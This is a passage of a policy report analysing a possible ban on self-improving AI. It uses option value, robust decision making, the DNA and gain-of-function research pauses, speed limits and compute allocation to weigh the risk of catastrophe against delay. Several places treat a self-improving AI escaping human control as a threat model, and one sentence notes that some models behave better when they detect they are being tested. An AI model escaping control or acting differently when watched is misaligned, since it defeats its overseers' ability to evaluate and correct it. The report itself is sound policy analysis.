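| 50 percent | Ban | None | Allow | Allow, staging |
| 80 percent | Ban | None | Allow | Allow |

Allowing AI fails whenever the probability of danger is 40 percent or more, and the ban fails when it is only 5 percent. Staging fails only when the probability is high and testers also miss much of the damage. A legislator who prefers staging could pay for trials to measure how much the testers miss before she relies on them. People who disagree about the probability of danger can still agree on this table and argue about which column applies.

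The method has weaknesses too. Nobody has shown that the 12 scenarios are equally likely, so the fact that staging fails in three and allowing AI fails in six doesn't show that staging is twice as safe. The results also depend on the chosen cutoff. If a policy failed whenever it was more than 20 units below the best, staging and the ban would each fail in five scenarios, and allowing AI in seven. The test also can't reveal a danger that the analyst left out. Every scenario here assumes that the ban works, so the table can't show how it would do if rival countries carried on.

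Robust decision making has been used longer in planning for water supplies and climate change than in AI policy, but proposals to use it for AI have begun to appear. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it to governments preparing for AI emergencies. Governments can't afford every capability they might need, so they should favor those that are useful in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones. Both criteria would support employing staff who can examine a dangerous model, whoever is right about how likely such a model is, but a costly ban is harder to justify by either criterion.

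*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises planners to prepare for a range of plausible and consequential futures "rather than debate precise probabilities". It suggests concrete signs that should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Claude led about 25 percent of Anthropic's research in August 2026, though the two measures may not count the same things.

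Some researchers already apply parts of this approach to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) chooses the rule for dividing computing power that has the smallest worst-case regret across 13 sets of assumptions. Gan studies speed limits when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to write and evaluate scenarios with and without a policy, because having people do this on the same scale would be too expensive. This makes it easier to cover many futures, but scenarios from one model may all overlook the same possibilities.

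Nobody seems to have published a full robust decision analysis of a ban on self-improving AI. Such an analysis would have to vary what the small table holds fixed, including how many countries obey the ban, how long it lasts and how much medical progress it delays. It would also have to include futures in which the ban itself causes a disaster. Without those, the ban would look safe in every future where AI is dangerous, just as it does under maximin.

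## Irreversible steps, learning and adjustable limits

So far, this report has treated a vote on a ban as a single choice among fixed policies. But Congress can vote again when it knows more, as long as its first decision leaves other options open. If Congress allows a self-improving AI that then escapes human control, no later vote can undo that. A legislator should therefore ask how much she could learn by waiting, and whether a ban would leave her free to act on what she learns.

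### What an answer is worth

Option value is economists' term for the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. They were thinking of decisions such as whether to dam a canyon, which people can postpone but can't undo once they build. Anyone who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will therefore build too readily. The argument applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

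Suppose that launching a self-improving AI gains 100 units if it is benign and loses 300 if it is dangerous, as in the earlier payoff table, and that the chance of danger is 20 percent. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. Waiting a year loses 10 units and has a 50 percent chance of revealing whether the system is dangerous. If the legislator finds out, she launches only if the system is benign, which is worth 0.8 × 100, or 80 on average. If she doesn't, she launches anyway, which is worth 20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 − 10, or 40, twice as much as launching now.

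An answer is worth 60 because it lets her avoid an expected loss of 0.2 × 300. If q is the chance that waiting a year brings an answer, waiting is worthwhile when 60q is more than 10, so q has to be above one in six. If nobody studied the problem that year, q would be near zero and she would lose 10 units for nothing.

The value of an answer also depends on p, the probability of danger. If p is below 25 percent, she would launch without more information, so an answer helps only if it stops a dangerous launch, and it is worth 300p. If p is above 25 percent, she would not launch, so an answer helps only if it shows that a launch is safe, and it is worth 100 × (1 − p). Even a certain answer isn't worth the wait if p is below about 3 percent or above 90 percent. For someone who thinks the loss would be 30,000 units instead of 300, the lower limit falls to about 0.03 percent.

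If the chance of an answer stayed at one half every year, she should keep waiting until she got one. But a year without an answer may be a sign that research can't provide one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that researchers can answer the question at all, and that if they can, they have an even chance of doing so each year. The chance of an answer is then 40 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second, 25 percent in the third and one in six in the fourth, which is too low to justify waiting any longer. On these numbers, she should support a pause of up to three years. If it ended without an answer, she would launch because she still values a launch at 20, though she would know no more about the danger than when she started. If she had put p above 25 percent, she would never launch without an answer, and the pause would become a permanent ban.

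A ban can also be hard to reverse, so waiting might not keep every option open. Officials who enforce it may want to keep their jobs, and legislators may fear being blamed for lifting it. Researchers would move to other fields, taking skills that nobody has written down. If h is the chance that the ban becomes permanent, waiting in the example is worth 50 × (1 − h) − 10, which is more than 20 only if h is below 40 percent. An end date in the law would lower h, but the ban might then expire before the answer was known.

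### Learning by waiting and learning by use

How fast to proceed depends on how people learn whether the technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that they learn simply as time passes. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. When the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back and keep suffering the damage.

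Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is flawed. For example, suppose the chance of a flaw starts at 20 percent, and a flawed technology has a hazard rate for disaster of 10 percent a year. After 10 years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw is about 8 percent, and after 20 it is about 3 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it would do least harm, and speed up only once a disaster has become unlikely.

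They also find that if the damage would be large, a technology that improves faster usually calls for slower adoption. One reason is that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. The other is that with faster growth, more of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little by comparison, while a disaster would cause damage that kept growing. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2 percent a year is worth about $33 today. If it grows by 4 percent, it is worth $100. In the first years, faster improvement can instead call for faster adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

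Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

These results depend on the assumption that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) drops this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms only by using AI in the real world, slow adoption also slows learning, and he finds that this generally favors faster adoption.

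The opening example shows how this one assumption changes the answer. Suppose the legislator can launch the AI for a share of users now and decide about the rest after a year. Gains and losses are proportional to that share, and she can't withdraw the AI from people who already have it. Waiting still means a loss of 10 if all users wait, and proportionally less if only some do. The chance of an answer is 50 percent whatever she does if she learns by waiting, but equals the share of users who have the AI if she learns by use.

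| Share launched now | Value if she learns by waiting | Value if she learns by use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 |
| 25 percent | 35 | 24 |
| 50 percent | 30 | 30 |
| 75 percent | 25 | 29 |
| All | 20 | 20 |

If she learns by waiting, she should launch nothing. If she learns by use, the best choice is to launch for about 58 percent of users, and a complete ban is the worst option because she loses from the delay and learns nothing.

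But the table assumes that a launch for a quarter of users can do only a quarter of the damage. If a single escaped system could cause the whole loss, a small launch would be as dangerous as a large one, and she would learn that the AI was dangerous too late to prevent the loss. A partial launch would then never be better than a full one. Learning by use works for harms that people can survive and correct, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice, but it is a poor way to find out whether a self-improving system will escape.

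Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for gradual adoption has the same limitation, because it also depends on damage being smaller when fewer sectors use the technology. Their examples of damage are disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and they note that existential risk may not fit their method of subtracting damage from output.

Researchers can also learn about self-improving AI by testing it in a sealed setting, which is why Bostrom prefers a pause after AGI exists. A ban on self-improvement would leave ordinary AI products in use, so people would keep learning about their faults. But if the ban also covered sealed experiments with automated research, it would remove the best source of evidence about self-improvement. Exempting these experiments would raise q, but it would also add some risk of an escape.

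In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles take a position between fast and slow adoption. They consider testing an algorithm on a limited group of users before its general release. They find that when such tests are cheap, requiring them and holding developers liable for harm comes close to the best outcome. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, they also show that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A tax high enough to stop an average developer may not stop one who is sure his product is harmless, even though that developer may be the most dangerous.

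Liability has drawbacks of its own. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Liability also can't compensate anyone after extinction, so developers who think only about lawsuits would ignore the worst outcome.

### What two research pauses taught

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The group had no evidence that these experiments would hurt anyone, but feared that altered bacteria could spread from the laboratory to people. Scientists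 almost everywhere seem to have complied, though no law required it.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume under precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. They kept a few experiments off limits. They had learned little about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, since hardly anyone had tested it, but they had worked out safer ways to proceed, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

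The pause gave scientists time to design containment, and better evidence about the risks came later, from experiments done inside it. In the late 1970s, researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) put the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the mice rarely if ever became infected. The NIH relaxed its rules after results like this and several years of work without an accident.

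The second pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. The US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted some of them.

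The NIH paid a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its report of more than 1,000 pages mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to estimate absolute risks. The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when its parent department introduced a special review for proposals of this kind. Scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the danger, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause.

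Both pauses ended when officials or scientists had agreed on a procedure, not because someone had shown that the research was safe. The halt in the Sanders–Casar bill would end the same way. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a legislator shouldn't assume a high q just because a bill creates an agency. She could raise q by funding the missing research during the halt. The gain-of-function debate still lacked good accident statistics after three years, though someone could have started collecting them in 2014.

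A procedure can still be valuable if it lets people take small steps and stop in time. Asilomar worked partly because a biologist could test a weakened bacterium on mice before anyone used a stronger one. AI developers can also test weaker models first, but some models behave better when they detect a test. The biologists of 1974 also had no products on the market and no investors, so they probably gave up less by waiting than AI companies would.

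### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by use in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't scale back down. The company learns both from scaling up and as time passes, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more eager than society to go ahead, either because other people bear part of the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains.

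The regulator can tax the company or limit what it does, but she doesn't know what it will learn or exactly what it wants. For each policy, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the way of learning and the preferences that would make the company's behavior worst for society, and they choose the policy whose worst case is best. They apply this maximin rule only to what the company learns and wants. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful and uses expected value for that, so she doesn't have to act as if the worst were certain.

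They prove that a speed limit, meaning a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, gives the best guarantee. The right cap is the level the regulator would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information.

The payoffs from the opening example show why a cap is safer than a tax. Society gains 100 from a benign launch and loses 300 from a dangerous one, so it should launch only if p is below 25 percent. A company that gets the whole gain but bears a third of the loss would launch whenever p is below 50 percent. At 40 percent it would go ahead, although society would lose 60 on average. A tax of 50 on launching would lower this company's threshold to 25 percent, the same as society's. But a company that bore almost none of the loss would pay the tax and still launch at nearly 50 percent. The regulator can't choose the right tax unless she knows how much of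 the loss the company bears.

With a cap, she doesn't need to know what the company has learned. If the company stops below the cap, it must have learned something discouraging, and anything bad enough to stop an eager company should be reason for society to stop too. If it learns something encouraging, it still has to stop at the cap, so society gives up some of the benefit of the company's knowledge in exchange for the guarantee.

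An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes the kind of case in which a tax fails badly. A company hears no bad news and so becomes gradually more optimistic, just enough to keep going, although society, with the same information, would want it to stop. If the harm is extreme and comes all at once, as in a pandemic from an engineered virus, the company may get no warning. Under many taxes, there is no limit to how much society can lose this way. A fixed cap stops the company however confident it has become.

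The cap has to be adjustable because the regulator learns too. She raises it when good evidence makes another step up worth the risk, and leaves it where it is when the evidence is bad. She may also keep it low for a while because waiting could bring information that she can use only if the technology hasn't already spread. In the opening example, where waiting gives an even chance of an answer, the best cap for the first year is zero, so a temporary ban can be one stage of a speed limit. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days sets the same pace whatever the evidence, though the testers' power to block a model would make his plan more responsive.

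Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, the moving cap is the only one a regulator would never later want to replace, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because Congress can't stop a future Congress from repealing its laws. Companies could ignore a policy that depended on a threat legislators wouldn't want to carry out.

The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the level of the technology and enforce the cap. For AI, the regulator could measure the computing used in training, but better algorithms produce more capable systems from the same amount of computing. The model also assumes that there is only one company, with no rival in another country that could continue without a cap, and that the regulator and the company start with the same estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful. A legislator whose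 estimates run from 0.1 to 75 percent can't work out where the cap should be until she chooses a figure, so the theorem is more useful for deciding what form a limit should take than how strict it should be.

In the basic model, waiting only reveals whether the technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that the results also hold if waiting gives people time to make it safer, provided that doing so gets no easier as the technology grows. But a regulator would then have to know how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

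### Capping both the risk and the delay

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes four ways the AI Futures Project has proposed to slow the leading companies. Companies could stop improving their best models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers. They could reserve minimum shares of their computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. They could do their AI research with models that are, say, nine months old. Or independent assessors could enforce a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

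The limit on risk would address the danger most directly, but if safety research went badly, companies might have to wait for years. A government that fears a foreign rival will also want a limit on the delay. Gan asks when a government can promise both limits. He applies his model to the AI Futures Project's full-speed takeoff, which lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of losing control, to see what limits would change. The cap on risk is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

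Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Under Gan's main estimate of how productive safety research is, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power is devoted to it, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months (18 plus 12). If research were only 0.57 times as productive, it would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for development. If it were any less productive, no rule could meet both the cap and the deadline.

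Gan also describes a plan that would keep both promises if research were at least 0.69 times as productive as his estimate. For a year, companies would put all their computing power into safety research and develop nothing new. Their computing power would quadruple in that year, so they could then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of it instead of half, and put the rest into safety research.

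| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can she promise both limits? | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13 percent |
| 1 (Gan's estimate) | Yes | 4.1 percent |

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. The 13 percent loss over five years would be spread unevenly. Customers would get nothing from these companies for 30 months and then better services than before, and few governments could keep such a policy in place.

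These results rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments about quantities that nobody has measured. Besides the 75 percent, the group judged that strict safety reviews would lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan calculates how productive safety research is by treating those reviews as a 12-month pause, and finds that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. If the pause is a poor approximation of the reviews, this estimate is wrong.

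Some of the conclusions depend heavily on these inputs. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. A six-month deadline would raise the minimum productivity from 0.57 to about 0.72. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent instead of 75 and the cap stayed the same, the minimum would fall to about 0.11. If half of what researchers learned from early models no longer applied to the last ones, Gan's plan would need safety research to be more productive than his main estimate.

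A monthly cap can also allow a high total risk. Three companies that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan does much better only because the danger stays far below the cap until near the end. A legislator who wanted to limit the total risk would do better to put a limit on the total into the law.

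If the regulator has to give up one of the promises, her choice of rule determines which. Under a cap on risk, the delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as estimated, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under fixed shares of computing power, the dates stay the same and the risk changes. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares in Gan's scenario would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models. Requiring them to do research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

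Timing matters for the same reason. In the main scenario, a pause does the most good at the start, when models are fairly safe and whatever people learn protects everything that comes later. After about month 16, the usual kind of pause does more harm than good. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best pause would start in the tenth month. Nobody has measured which of these scenarios is closer to the truth, either.

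### Committing before the answer arrives

A legislature may have to set the shares of computing power before it learns how safety research works. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses minimax regret to choose fixed shares across 13 cases. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best similar rule a fully informed regulator could have chosen. In some of the cases, safety research is weaker or its results don't carry over to later models. In others, safety research also makes AI more capable, or the danger continues after development ends.

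Suppose customers can give up at most 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months. If customers can use the computing power freed when development ends, the best fixed rule gives 50 percent of computing power to developing better models, 14.5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Its largest regret is 5.9 percentage points. If they can't, the best rule cuts development to 41 percent, and its largest regret is 4.9 points.

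The risk of catastrophe remains high even though these regrets are small. The first rule leaves a 58 percent risk in the main case and a 99 percent risk in the worst case, where the danger continues after development ends. Its regret in the worst case is nearly zero because an informed regulator with the same budget could hardly have done better. In the main case, a larger budget would lower the risk much more than dividing the small one more cleverly.

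Nearly all the regret comes from cases where safety research also makes AI more capable. Development then goes faster and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could choose more safety research. In the first example, finding out in advance whether this happens would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it at all. But a regulator who wants to cap both risk and delay most needs to know how strong safety research is. What a legislator should try to learn during a pause therefore depends on the kind of limit she plans to set when it ends.
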